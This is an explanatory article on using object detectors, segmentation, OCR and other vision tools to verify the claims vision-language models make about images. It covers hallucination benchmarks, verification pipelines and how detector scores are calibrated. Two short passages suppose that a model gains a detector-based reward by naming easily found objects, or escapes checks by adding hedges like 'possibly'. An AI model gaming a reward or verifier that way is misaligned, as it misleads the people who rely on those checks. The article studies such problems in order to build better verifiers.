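# Object detectors and specialist vision tools as verifiers of multimodal claims

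## Claims about images and two ways to check them

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. VLMs caption photos, read documents and answer questions about scenes, and sometimes they describe things that are not in the image. One way to catch these errors is to take a response apart and hand each statement to a separate vision tool, such as an object detector or a text reader. Suppose that a VLM describes a photo of a street like this:

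> A man in a red jacket is eating outside a shop with the sign "BREWERY". Three dogs lie beside him, and a bicycle leans against the wall. There are no cars in the street.

In the photo the jacket is blue, the man is reading a newspaper, the sign reads "BAKERY", there are two dogs, and there is no bicycle. The rest is correct.

A hallucination is a statement in a response that the image does not bear out. A claim is one checkable statement from a response, true or false. The description above contains at least seven, one of each type that matters for choosing a tool:

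| Type of claim | Claim in the description | In the photo |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is a bicycle | No bicycle |
| Absence | There are no cars in the street | Correct |
| Count | There are three dogs | Two dogs |
| Attribute | The jacket is red | It is blue |
| Text | The sign reads "BREWERY" | It reads "BAKERY" |
| Relation | The dogs are beside the man | Correct |
| Action | The man is eating | He is reading |

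Relation, attribute and action claims all presuppose that an object exists, so a check usually starts with existence. For example, the relation claim "A bicycle leans against the wall" can be true only if there is a bicycle.

Verifiers need to check more than which objects are in an image. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), annotators rewrote the wrong parts of about 1,400 responses from an early VLM. Objects accounted for only 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0% and actions for 5.3%, and the rest were mixed.

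If the VLM adds that the man's wife is inside the shop, the photo neither confirms nor contradicts it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) calls such unverifiable claims "extrinsic" hallucinations and contradicted ones "intrinsic". Both fall under the definition above, since the image supports neither. Omission is another borderline case. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) counts the omission of essential features as a form of object hallucination. The more common view is that a description is a summary and may leave things out, so an omission makes a response less complete but not false.

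### Model judges and specialist tools

A verifier is any system that takes an image and a claim and returns a verdict on whether the image supports the claim. There are two main kinds.

A model judge is a general VLM that is given an image and asked to assess a claim or a whole response about it. It can take any question that can be put into words, such as whether the man is eating, whether he looks annoyed, or whether the sign belongs to the shop. It answers in text and may add reasons, but those reasons are also generated and can contain the same errors as the response being checked.

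A specialist tool is a vision model for one task, such as detection, segmentation or text reading. It outputs boxes, masks or character strings that a person can lay over the photo to check. If a detector puts a box around a litter bin and labels it "bicycle", anyone can see the mistake.

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with coordinates, a label such as "dog", and a detection score. The score measures how well the box matches the label and is not the probability that the object is present. Many detectors are limited to a fixed list of object types. An open-vocabulary detector also takes a free-text query, so the user can look for "bicycle" or "man in a blue jacket". The user sets a threshold, and only boxes that score above it count as detections. A detector can report an object that is not there, called a false positive, or fail to detect one that is,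 called a miss. For the street photo, the query "dog" should return two boxes, which helps check both whether dogs are present and how many there are. The query "bicycle" should return no boxes.

A segmentation model marks the exact pixels of an object instead of drawing a box. It takes an image and, in many models, a hint about what to mark, such as a point, a box or a phrase. The output is a mask, a grid the size of the image with a one at every pixel of the object and a zero everywhere else. A box around the man also includes some pavement and perhaps part of a dog, but a good mask of his jacket includes little else, so a program can use it to check the jacket's colour, measure its area, or test whether it touches another mask. Instance segmentation is better for counting because it gives each dog its own mask. Semantic segmentation gives every dog pixel the same label, so two dogs lying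 against each other merge into one patch.

An optical character recognition (OCR) system finds and transcribes the writing in an image. It needs only the image as input and returns character strings, usually with a box and a confidence score for each. Many systems first locate the lines of text and then convert each line into characters, so they can miss a sign or misread it. For the street photo, the output should include "BAKERY", which a program can compare with "BREWERY" letter by letter. The string alone does not show whether the word is on a sign or a paper bag, and only the box distinguishes the two.

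Visual question answering (VQA) models fall between the two kinds of verifier. They give short answers to questions about an image ("What colour is the jacket?" "Blue"), so they are narrower than a model judge, but like a judge they produce no box or mask to inspect. The kinds are also used together, as in *Woodpecker* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023), which used a detector for existence and count, a VQA model for attributes, and a model judge to rate some of the corrected responses.

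Using a specialist tool as a verifier requires a way to turn the claim into an input for the tool and a rule to turn the output into a verdict. For the claim "There are three dogs", the query is "dog" and the rule is "exactly three boxes above the threshold". "There is a dog" uses the same query with the rule "at least one box". Either step can introduce an error even when the detector works correctly. For example, if the query is "animal" instead of "dog", the detector may correctly box a pigeon, which the rule then counts as a dog.

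### Checking a finished claim or informing the model beforehand

Detectors can also help a VLM before it answers. In *From Pixels to Tokens*, Shang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) run a detector on the image and add each detected object's category and box coordinates to the VLM's prompt. They note that detections with little connection to the question may distract the model. Their method, PATCH, therefore adds a small set of trainable "virtual tokens" between the image and the list of detections to help the VLM pick out the relevant ones, and leaves the rest of the VLM unchanged.

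A detector can supply input to a VLM or verify its finished response. When detections are used as input, the detector runs before there is any claim to check, so it has to list whatever it can find. The VLM may ignore the list or repeat an error from it, and it produces a single answer with no separate verdict. In verification, the claims in the response determine what the detector looks for, and anyone who reads the record can see where the detector and the response disagree. Verification adds a step after every response and can test only what the response mentions.

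Some methods that correct a description after it is written also use no specialist tool. Zhou and colleagues train a second VLM as a reviser. Their program treats objects in the draft as doubtful if the first model gave them a low probability or if they appear late in the text. It replaces these objects with a placeholder, and the reviser rewrites the description from the image. The process uses no boxes or masks, so the reviser's text again has to be taken on trust or checked by other means.

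### The usual measures

Most experiments on hallucination report one or more of five measures, three of which rely on the same human labels. The labels come from COCO (also written MSCOCO), a widely used dataset of everyday photos. For a large part of the dataset, people have written captions and outlined the objects that belong to 80 types.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) introduced CHAIR, which counts invented objects in captions. A program uses a list of synonyms to map the words of a caption to the 80 COCO object types, so that "player" becomes "person", and compares them with the objects that people outlined in the photo or named in their own captions of it. The instance rate, CHAIR-i, is the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. The sentence rate, CHAIR-s, is the share of sentences with at least one hallucinated object.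 Later work often counts a whole response as one "sentence". For example, *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) applies CHAIR-s to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The first two sentences of the street description mention a man, dogs and a bicycle, and only the bicycle is false, so the instance rate is one in three. The red jacket, the third dog, the sign and the eating do not affect the rate. The last sentence correctly says there are no cars, but simple word matching would detect "cars" without the "no" before it and count the claim as a second hallucination.

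Object HalBench uses two rates nearly identical to CHAIR's. In Yu and colleagues' version, the VLM writes detailed descriptions of 300 COCO photos in answer to eight different prompts, and ChatGPT extracts the objects, replacing the synonym list. The response-level rate is the share of responses with at least one hallucinated object, out of those that mention any COCO object. The mention-level rate is the share of object mentions that are hallucinated. The names and set-up vary between papers, so figures under the same name are comparable only when the set-ups match. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) reports the two rates as CHAIR-s and CHAIR-i, and *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) uses 500 photos and exact word matching.

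POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) asks a model yes/no questions such as "Is there a dog in the image?" instead of having it describe the image freely. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) used six questions for each of 500 COCO photos, three about objects in the photo and three about absent objects, called negatives. Random negatives can be any absent object. Popular negatives are the absent objects that occur most often in the whole dataset. Adversarial negatives are the absent objects that most often appear alongside what is in the photo; for a man with two dogs, one would probably be a frisbee. Researchers report accuracy and F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of objects present that get a "yes").

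Li and colleagues also made a version of POPE for photos without human labels, taking the list of objects from SEEM, a segmentation model. SEEM's output then determines what counts as true, and its set of labels shapes the test. *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) describes a broader version of POPE, with 27,000 questions across the COCO, A-OKVQA and GQA image collections.

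*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests claims about attributes and relations as well as existence. People labelled its 1,004 photos for all three, covering 337 object types compared with COCO's 80. The free-description part of the benchmark scores responses on the objects they invent and on how many of the real ones they cover. Only the yes/no part tests attributes and relations. AMBER counts number and action as attributes, and uses "relation" only for whether two objects are in direct contact. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) describes AMBER's relation category as covering spatial and semantic relationships in general, which is more than the original questions test.

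*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is a general test of VLMs with 14 subtasks, all in yes/no form. Each image has two questions, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". A subtask's score is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly, so the maximum is 200. Work on hallucination often uses only the existence, count, position and colour subtasks, which *Generate, but Verify* (2025) groups under the name MME-Hall. This selection leaves out the full test's OCR subtask.

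CHAIR, Object HalBench and the standard form of POPE use COCO's human object annotations. AMBER takes some of its photos from the unlabelled COCO test set but has its own annotations, and Fu and colleagues wrote MME's questions and answers by hand. The difference matters when a detector was trained on COCO labels, because it then shares the first three benchmarks' definition of an object.

### Preference pairs and rewards

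A verdict can do more than correct one response. It can also help to train the VLM, in one of two forms.

A preference pair consists of two outputs for the same input, one of them marked as better. For the street photo, the better output might be "Two dogs lie beside him" and the worse one "Three dogs lie beside him". Training on many such pairs makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, does this without a separate scoring model. It adjusts the VLM so that the ratio of the better output's probability to the worse one's is higher than in a frozen copy made before training.

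How the pair is made affects what the model can learn from it. Two independently written descriptions differ in length, wording and choice of detail as well as in truth, and even a person may find it hard to say which is better overall. Yu and colleagues avoided this by having annotators correct only the hallucinated parts, so the two outputs differ little except where one is wrong. A detector could mark the better output in place of a person.

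In reinforcement learning, a program or another model gives each output a reward, a number that is higher for better outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. A simple reward from a detector might add one point for each mentioned object that the detector finds and subtract one for each that it does not. Training then reinforces whatever raises the score, including habits unrelated to accuracy, a problem known as reward hacking. Under this rule, a VLM could raise its score by naming every easily detected object in the photo, but would gain nothing by getting a jacket's colour right.

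## How a response is checked and corrected with vision tools

*Woodpecker*, the 2023 method from Yin and colleagues, corrects a finished description without retraining the VLM that generated it. It uses three other models: GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that cannot process images; Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector; and BLIP-2, a VQA model. Later systems have kept much of Woodpecker's sequence of steps.

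### One sentence in five stages

In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, a VLM described a photo as showing an elephant walking on dirt ground with a blue bag and a tyre nearby, but the photo shows two tyres. Yin and colleagues give the original and corrected sentences. The intermediate outputs in the table below follow from their templates and prompts.

| Stage | Model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Concept extraction | GPT-3.5 | elephant, bag, tyre |
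| Questions | Fixed template | Is there any elephant in the image? How many are there? (The same for bag and tyre) |
| | GPT-3.5 | What is the elephant doing? What colour is the bag? |
| Validation | Grounding DINO | One box for elephant, one for bag, two for tyre |
| | BLIP-2 | "walking", "blue" |
| Visual claims | Templates and a small language model | There is 1 elephant. There is 1 bag. There are 2 tyres. The elephant is walking. The bag is blue. |
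| Rewriting | GPT-3.5 | The same description with two tyres, and box coordinates after each object |

The later stages depend on the list of objects that GPT-3.5 produces in the extraction stage. The model has to name each object in the singular, merge similar ones into a general category, and leave out anything abstract. If it misses an object, the detector doesn't search for it, and the object stays in the description unchecked.

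Every object on the list gets the same question about whether it is in the image and how many there are. GPT-3.5 writes the other questions based on the sentence's claims about each object. It is prompted to write simple questions that can be answered by looking at the image, preferably about one object at a time.

At the validation stage, Grounding DINO searches for each object with its default thresholds, and the number of boxes it returns becomes the count for that object. BLIP-2 answers the remaining questions in a word or two. Yin and colleagues chose a VQA model for these questions because its answers, though shorter, contained fewer hallucinations than those of a general VLM.

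A program then turns the results into plain statements. Two boxes for "tyre" become "There are 2 tyres", and no boxes for "bicycle" would become "There is no bicycle". For attributes, a small language model merges each question with its answer, so "What colour is the bag?" and "blue" become "The bag is blue".

Finally, GPT-3.5 receives these statements and the original description, with instructions to change as little as possible, make the numbers match, and add the box coordinates. In the elephant example, the coordinates for the tyres are (0.634, 0.797, 0.795, 0.873) and (0.0, 0.874, 0.21, 0.987). They give the left, top, right and bottom edges of each box as fractions of the image's width and height, so a reader can find one tyre at the lower right and the other in the bottom left corner.

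GPT-3.5 does all this without seeing the photo. If Grounding DINO mistakes a bucket for a tyre, the rewritten description will contain an extra tyre. If the detector misses a real bicycle, GPT-3.5 will delete the true statement about it. The coordinates help a reader catch the extra tyre but not the missing bicycle, which has no coordinates.

### What the corrections gained

Yin and colleagues tested Woodpecker on four open VLMs from 2023. Their version of POPE asked six questions about each of 50 images, or 300 questions for each type of negative. The pipeline has nothing to correct in a bare "yes", so a program first expanded each answer into a claim such as "Yes, there is a dog in the image." The table gives percentages before and after correction.

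| VLM | Accuracy, random negatives | Recall, random negatives | Accuracy, adversarial negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 86.00 → 87.67 | 84.00 → 78.67 | 73.33 → 80.67 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.67 → 85.33 | 34.67 → 77.33 | 55.00 → 82.33 |
| mPLUG-Owl | 62.00 → 86.33 | 94.67 → 78.00 | 56.33 → 81.00 |
| Otter | 72.33 → 86.67 | 91.33 → 78.67 | 66.67 → 83.00 |

MiniGPT-4 rose from 54.67% to 85.33%, but the four models' similar final scores are more informative. On random negatives, correction shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 31 points to little more than two. Recall settled between 77% and 79% for all four, whether it had started at 35% or 95%. On adversarial negatives, MiniGPT-4 started 18 points behind LLaVA and finished ahead of it. All four were corrected using the same verifier, Grounding DINO, so these figures probably describe the verifier more than the VLMs, and it seems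 to limit how well the corrected models can do.

A VLM that already scores near the maximum has little to gain from correction. LLaVA's precision on random negatives rose from 87.50% to 95.93%, but its recall fell from 84.00% to 78.67%. Over 300 questions, it gave 13 fewer false "yes" answers and 8 fewer correct ones, a net gain of 5 questions. Lowering the detector's threshold might have kept some of the real objects, but it could also have let false ones back in, and the detection score is a poor guide to where to set the threshold.

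On MME, the effect of correction depended on the type of claim. LLaVA's existence score was 195 out of 200 both before and after correction. Its count score rose from 95 to 160 and its colour score from 78.33 to 155, but its position score rose only from 53.33 to 55. Always answering "yes" would score 50, so LLaVA's answers about position were almost uninformative both before and after correction. Yin and colleagues suspect that BLIP-2 is weak at judging positions and that GPT-3.5 cannot work them out from coordinates.

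To find out which tool produced which gain, they replaced the VLM with a program that answers "yes" to every MME question. Adding only the detector produced most of the improvement on existence and count questions, and adding only BLIP-2 produced the improvement on colour questions. With both tools, 79.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 50% when every answer is "yes". The remaining fifth were wrong answers that the pipeline didn't change and right answers that it made wrong.

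These tests all use yes/no questions, which name the object to look for. With a free description, GPT-3.5 must first pick out the objects mentioned, then rewrite whole sentences. Yin and colleagues tested this on only ten description requests, with GPT-4V, OpenAI's VLM at the time, as the judge. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, LLaVA rose from 7.1 to 7.8, Otter from 7.0 to 8.5 and mPLUG-Owl from 5.4 to 5.7. Scores for detail mostly rose too, but this is partly an artefact of the added coordinates. GPT-4V gave the elephant description 6 for detail before correction and 9 after, and cited the boxes as a reason.

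A later result on free descriptions is clearly weaker. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports in its appendix that on Object HalBench with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a newer version of LLaVA, Woodpecker reduced the response-level rate from 52.7% to 39.6%, but the mention-level rate only from 27.9% to 26.4%. Woodpecker could have cleaned up responses with a single invented object and left most of those with several. It could also have removed real objects along with the invented ones, which would keep the mention-level rate high because that rate is a share of all the objects that remain.

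The detector is probably not the main reason for the weak result. In the same comparison, a method that uses Grounding DINO to choose among five candidates for each sentence while the VLM is still writing reached 33.5% and 17.6%. This method can pick another candidate instead of repairing a bad sentence, although generating the candidates makes it slower. Woodpecker's losses on free text may therefore come largely from extraction and rewriting, two steps that POPE hardly tests.

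### Letting a model choose the tools

Woodpecker has no tool for reading text. Only BLIP-2 could catch the false "BREWERY" sign in the street photo from the previous section, and only if GPT-3.5 happened to write a question about the sign. In *Unified Hallucination Detection for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) added more tools and had a VLM choose among them. Their system, UNIHD, runs on either GPT-4V or Google's Gemini.

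The VLM first splits the response into claims. For each claim it then writes an input for every tool that could help, and "none" for the others, so that choosing a tool and preparing its input are a single step. The options are:

- Grounding DINO, for objects;
- MAERec, a model that reads writing in photos;
- a Google search, for facts that no photo can settle, such as where a soft drink was invented;
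- the VLM itself, for attributes such as colours, positions and actions.

In Chen and colleagues' example, the claim is about the colour of an athlete's uniform. The VLM sends "athlete" and "uniform" to Grounding DINO, which returns two boxes for each. The VLM also writes the question "What color is the uniform of the athlete on the right side?" and answers it itself. It enters "none" for MAERec and the search engine. The detector can confirm that there are athletes and uniforms, but the only evidence about the colour comes from the same VLM that will judge the claim.

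UNIHD then puts all the results into one prompt with the image and the claims, and the VLM labels each claim as hallucinatory or not and gives a reason. UNIHD does not rewrite the response. Unlike GPT-3.5 in Woodpecker, the VLM can see the photo, so it can reject an incorrect bounding box, but it can also reject a correct one.

To test UNIHD, Chen and colleagues built MHaluBench, a set of 620 examples with a label for every claim. It contains 200 image descriptions, 200 answers to questions about images, and 220 images that an image generator made from text prompts. For the generated images, the claims come from the prompt and are checked against the image. Three annotators labelled the claims, and their agreement was 0.822 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Every system in the test received the same ready-made claims, so the results do not include errors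 in splitting a response into claims.

The comparison was with "self-check", in which the VLM judges the claims without tools, either with no worked examples in the prompt or with two. The measure is macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 score for hallucinated claims and the F1 score for correct ones. With GPT-4V, the results for individual claims were:

| Task | Self-check, no examples | Self-check, two examples | UNIHD |
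|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions and answers (image-to-text) | 74.97 | 79.08 | 81.63 |
| Generated images (text-to-image) | 75.45 | 80.67 | 85.82 |

UNIHD beat the better self-check by moderate margins, about two and a half points on image-to-text and about five on text-to-image. On image-to-text, putting two worked examples in the prompt had already improved GPT-4V by about four points, more than the tools added afterwards.

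The gain came from catching more hallucinations. On image-to-text, UNIHD found 85.29% of the hallucinated claims, compared with 79.98% for the two-example self-check, and on text-to-image it found 86.67%, compared with 74.87%. But it accepted slightly fewer of the correct claims, 77.74% compared with 78.35% on image-to-text. Woodpecker made the same tradeoff with LLaVA on POPE, but UNIHD's drop was much smaller, perhaps because GPT-4V could overrule a tool when the photo contradicted it.

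Tools helped most with text in the image and outside facts, where GPT-4V and Gemini had little evidence on their own. The tools helped least with attributes, which fits the design, since the "tool" for attributes was the judging VLM answering another question.

Chen and colleagues show two ways in which UNIHD fails. In one case, a tool returned wrong evidence, and the VLM relied on it and reached a wrong verdict. In the other, the tools returned correct evidence, but GPT-4V kept its original verdict. Instructing the VLM to rely more on the tools would reduce the second kind of error but increase the first, unless the VLM could tell which evidence was reliable. Chen and colleagues do not report how often each kind occurs.

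### The design in 2026

*OmniHallu* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the same approach to video and audio and uses newer models. GPT-4.1 splits the text into claims. For images, claims about objects go to Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, a later version of the detector, while claims about attributes, relations and events go to three large VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL2.5-78B and GPT-4.1), which vote with equal weight. GPT-5.2 then makes the final decision based on the verdicts and the evidence.

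The detector is the only specialist tool left for images. General VLMs now answer the questions that Woodpecker sent to a VQA model, and no separate tool reads text.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on their own benchmark of 10,000 samples, half of them images. They kept a sample only if all three annotators agreed, which removed about a quarter of the original set and presumably many of the doubtful cases. Macro-F1 for the image tasks was:

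| System | Image-to-text | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Self-check with GPT-4.1 | 76.91 | 75.16 |
| UNIHD with GPT-4.1 | 78.88 | 78.45 |
| OmniHallu, GPT-4.1 decides | 78.44 | 76.79 |
| OmniHallu, GPT-5.2 decides | 82.95 | 81.81 |

The full version of OmniHallu wins clearly, but only because GPT-5.2 makes the final decision. With GPT-4.1 in that role, it falls slightly behind UNIHD using the same model, despite its newer detector and panel of VLMs. For images, these results are therefore better evidence for a strong final judge than for a new arrangement of tools. UNIHD's tools still added two to three points over the self-check with a VLM more recent than GPT-4V. This gain is somewhat smaller than in 2024, although the benchmarks differ.

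Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to measure what each contributes. On image-to-text, judging the response as a whole instead of splitting it into claims lowered macro-F1 from 82.95 to 75.02. Removing the vote of several experts lowered it to 77.64. None of these tests removed only the detector, Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro, so they do not measure its contribution. Object hallucinations were the easiest type to catch and relation hallucinations the hardest, but that alone does not show that the detector helps, since a VLM may also handle objects better than relations.

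Small objects remain a problem even with better models. Yang and colleagues read through 50 wrong verdicts for each task, and most of the errors on images involved small or largely hidden objects, or subtle differences in attributes. The detector often missed the small objects.

Checking also takes time and money. Yang and colleagues estimate about 3 seconds and $0.02 per sample for a self-check, 12 seconds and $0.08 for UNIHD, and 15 seconds and $0.12 for the full OmniHallu. To reduce this, they trained a small VLM to judge claims directly and send low-confidence ones to the full set of experts. Only 34.2% of samples then needed the experts, the average fell to about 6 seconds and $0.05 per sample, and macro-F1 was 80.52.

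### Mentions that assert nothing

Splitting a response into claims made the largest difference in Yang and colleagues' tests, but it is easy to make mistakes at this step that no tool can correct. For example, "a bench for people to sit on" mentions people but does not say that any are in the photo. If a program picks out "people" and sends it to a detector, the detector may correctly find nobody, and the program will then report a hallucination in a true sentence.

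Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, call such mentions non-assertive and distinguish four kinds:

| Kind | Example | What goes wrong if a detector looks for the object |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | No people, so the sentence counts as false |
| Negation | "no cars are visible" | No cars, so the sentence counts as false |
| Depiction | "a painting of a ship" | The verdict depends on whether the detector accepts a painted ship |
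| Hedge | "possibly a remote control" | A guess counts as a firm statement |

Some of these sentences can be checked. For the absence claim "No cars are visible", a verifier can query "car", but it must reverse the rule so that an empty result supports the sentence. It can also check whether there is a painting. Errors arise when a verifier treats every object word as a claim that the object is present.

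Hsu and colleagues collected 25,497 object mentions from five VLMs' descriptions of COCO photos. Using only the text, OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled whether each mention asserted that the object was in the photo. Two people relabelled a sample of 250 mentions, and their labels matched GPT-4o's 90.9% of the time on average.

The problem was small enough to ignore with older VLMs. Only 1.3% of LLaVA-1.5's object mentions were non-assertive, and 28.2% of the objects it asserted were hallucinated. For the four newer VLMs, from the Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision-2 families, 4.2% to 5.0% of object mentions were non-assertive, and the hallucination rate had dropped to between 5.7% and 8.9%. As a result, non-assertive mentions made up 28% to 37% of the objects that CHAIR counted as hallucinated in the newer models' descriptions, compared with about 2% for LLaVA-1.5. About a third of a recent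 VLM's apparent errors may not be errors, at least by this measure and on these photos.

Even when a measure uses a language model to read the text, it can mistake mentions that don't assert an object's presence for hallucinations. THRONE, which asks a language model whether a description implies that an object exists, counted about half of all such mentions as hallucinations, as did CHAIR, which matches words. THRONE handled most negations correctly but wrongly counted 58% to 66% of depictions, more than CHAIR did. The question put to the language model should be whether the text asserts that the object is in the image.

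Woodpecker's prompts already do some of this. They limit the list of objects to those the sentence describes with certainty ("in a certain tone"), and rule out questions about anything introduced with words such as "maybe" or "likely". They have no specific instructions for purposes or depictions.

Hsu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise non-assertive mentions from the text and remove them before any check. It caught 62% to 69% of these mentions. It also removed some real hallucinations, only 0.2% for LLaVA-1.5 but 2% to 4% for the newer models, probably because those models word hallucinations and non-assertive mentions in similar ways.

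Hedges are the hardest kind to filter, and it is debatable whether they should be exempt from checking. A user may well read "possibly a bird" as a weak claim that there is a bird. If a verifier skips every hedge, any hallucinated claim with "possibly" in it goes unchecked, and a VLM trained on that verifier's verdicts might learn to add the word.

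## What a detector's score means

Woodpecker counts every box that scores above Grounding DINO's default thresholds. Whether that is safe depends on how the detector computes the score.

### From an image and a query to scored boxes

Open-vocabulary detectors all work by comparing vectors (lists of numbers). One network turns the image into many vectors, each representing a patch or a candidate region, and another turns the query into one or more vectors of the same length. Training gives matching regions and phrases similar vectors, so their dot product (the sum of the products of corresponding entries) is large for a good match.

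The simplest design to follow is OWL-ViT, which Minderer, Gritsenko and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Simple Open-Vocabulary Object Detection with Vision Transformers*. It works in five steps:

1. The image encoder divides the photo into patches and outputs a vector for each. The smallest version has 576 patches.
2. From each patch's vector, the detector predicts one box and one object vector, z.
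3. The text encoder turns the query, such as "dog", into a single vector, t.
4. The detector gives each box a score.
5. A program discards the boxes that score below the threshold.

*Video OWL-ViT* (2023) describes the calculation in step 4, which amounts to:

score = σ(a (z · t) + b)

Here z · t is the dot product, a and b are a scale and a shift learned in training, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The query does not affect the first two steps, so "dog" and "bicycle" get the same 576 boxes for the street photo, but with different scores.

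OWLv2 keeps this design and adds far more training data. According to *Vision-Language Model for Accurate Crater Detection* (2026), OWLv2's developers used OWL-ViT to draw boxes on a web collection of about 10 billion images with text, then trained the new models on about 2 billion of them. So most of OWLv2's training boxes come from an earlier detector rather than people.

Grounding DINO, by Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), combines image and text much earlier. The image vectors and the text vectors pass through several layers that adjust each set in light of the other. The detector then has more than 10,000 image vectors, and it picks 900 of them as candidates with this formula, in slightly simplified notation:

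candidates = Top₉₀₀(max(X Tᵀ))

X holds the image vectors and T the text vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. X Tᵀ contains the dot product of every image vector with every text vector. "max" takes each image vector's highest dot product, and "Top₉₀₀" keeps the 900 image vectors with the highest values as candidates. A decoder then refines the candidates, using the image and the text again, and outputs a box for each. The final scores come from the dot products of each refined candidate with the text vectors. Since the text affects every stage, "dog" and "a photo of a dog" can produce different boxes as well as different scores.

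YOLO-World is fast because it encodes the text in advance. *Ref-YOLO-World* (2026) explains that YOLO-World uses the stored text vectors both to process the image and to match the candidate regions. YOLO-World reduces each phrase to a single vector, so "man in a blue jacket" has no separate vector for "blue" to compare with the jacket.

### Why the score is not a probability

A detector's score between 0 and 1 can be read as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of all claims with a score of about 0.7 are true. The design of these detectors does not guarantee calibration.

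Training is one reason OWL-ViT's scores don't match true frequencies. For each image, Minderer and colleagues trained the detector on objects known to be present and objects known to be absent, and added random object types until there were at least 50 negatives. The scores reflect this artificial mixture, whereas a VLM's false claims are mostly about plausible objects. Training also used focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the detector already gets right, so it does not push the scores towards true frequencies.

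A detector's score describes one box, whereas a claim such as "There is a bicycle" is about the whole image. When the image has no bicycle, a program that takes the highest of 576 or 900 box scores will still confirm the claim if any one of them exceeds the threshold.

Average precision (AP), the usual test of a detector, does not reveal the problem either. It measures how well the detector's scores rank correct boxes above wrong ones. Halving all of a detector's scores would leave its AP unchanged, but a threshold of 0.3 would then remove every box that used to score between 0.3 and 0.6. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) criticize AP for this in *SAM 3* and note that it can leave detectors hard to use in practice. The ranking itself can also be wrong. *ProCal* (2026) found that detectors that first propose regions and then label them often rank objects of types unseen in training below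 pieces of background.

Calibration requires a sample of claims like those the verifier will check, each with the detector's score and a person's judgement of whether the object is there. A program can then group the claims by score and count how many in each group are true, or choose the threshold with the best balance of false positives and misses. *From Pixels to Concepts* (2026) used the second method on LVIS, a labelled dataset with about 1,200 object types, many of them rare. It tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and chose 0.2 for OWLv2 and 0.15 for YOLO-World. These thresholds worked best on that dataset, but a score of 0.2 still does not mean a 20% chance that the object is there.

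The sample also has to use the same query wording as the verifier. *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) reports that, in tests on plants, the same object may score 0.78 with one wording and 0.15 with another. It concludes that each combination of detector and wording needs its own threshold.

The share of false claims in the sample matters just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector finds no box above the threshold for 80% of hallucinated objects and 10% of real ones. If 30% of the objects a VLM mentions are hallucinated, close to the rate Hsu and colleagues found for LLaVA-1.5, then an empty result correctly indicates a hallucination 77% of the time. If only 6% are hallucinated, as with the best of the newer models they tested, it does so only 34% of the time. About two out of three deletions would then remove a real object, even with the same detector and threshold.

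SAM 3, Meta's segmentation model (Carion et al.), partly provides a score for presence through an additional output that estimates whether the named object is anywhere in the image. Each candidate's own score estimates only whether that candidate matches, assuming the object is present. The final score is the product of the two, so a candidate with a score of 0.9 ends up at 0.09 if the presence estimate is 0.1.

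Carion and colleagues measured how well the model decides whether an object is present, using the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Adding the presence output raised the coefficient from 0.77 to 0.82. In a separate experiment, training with more hard negatives (phrases for plausible but absent objects) raised it from 0.44 to 0.68. The two experiments had different starting points, but they suggest that the choice of training examples matters at least as much as the extra output.

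### Changing only the wording

Thakur and Singhal (2026) built *LexiDet-OVD*, a benchmark that keeps the image, the object and the detector fixed and varies only the query. It has 1,000 images and 30 object types from each of two datasets, COCO and LVIS. They set aside 200 of the COCO images for calibration and scored the detectors on the other 800.

The main test uses only wordings approved as equivalent, such as "bicycle", "bike", "bicycles" and "a photo of a bicycle". There are 193 for COCO, about six per object type, and 120 for LVIS, exactly four per type. "Vehicle" and "bicycle on the road" don't mean the same thing as "bicycle", so Thakur and Singhal report them separately. They ran the main test only on images that contain the object.

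The measure is AP50, a version of average precision that counts a box as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, so it ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. The table gives AP50 with the worst and the best of the equivalent wordings for each object type, averaged over the 30 types.

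| Detector | COCO, worst wording | COCO, best wording | LVIS, worst wording | LVIS, best wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO (Tiny) | 60.4 | 83.8 | 35.0 | 64.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 47.9 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 44.5 |
| OWLv2 | 74.8 | 80.2 | 68.7 | 73.8 |
| YOLO-World-v2 | 72.3 | 78.9 | 42.7 | 55.6 |

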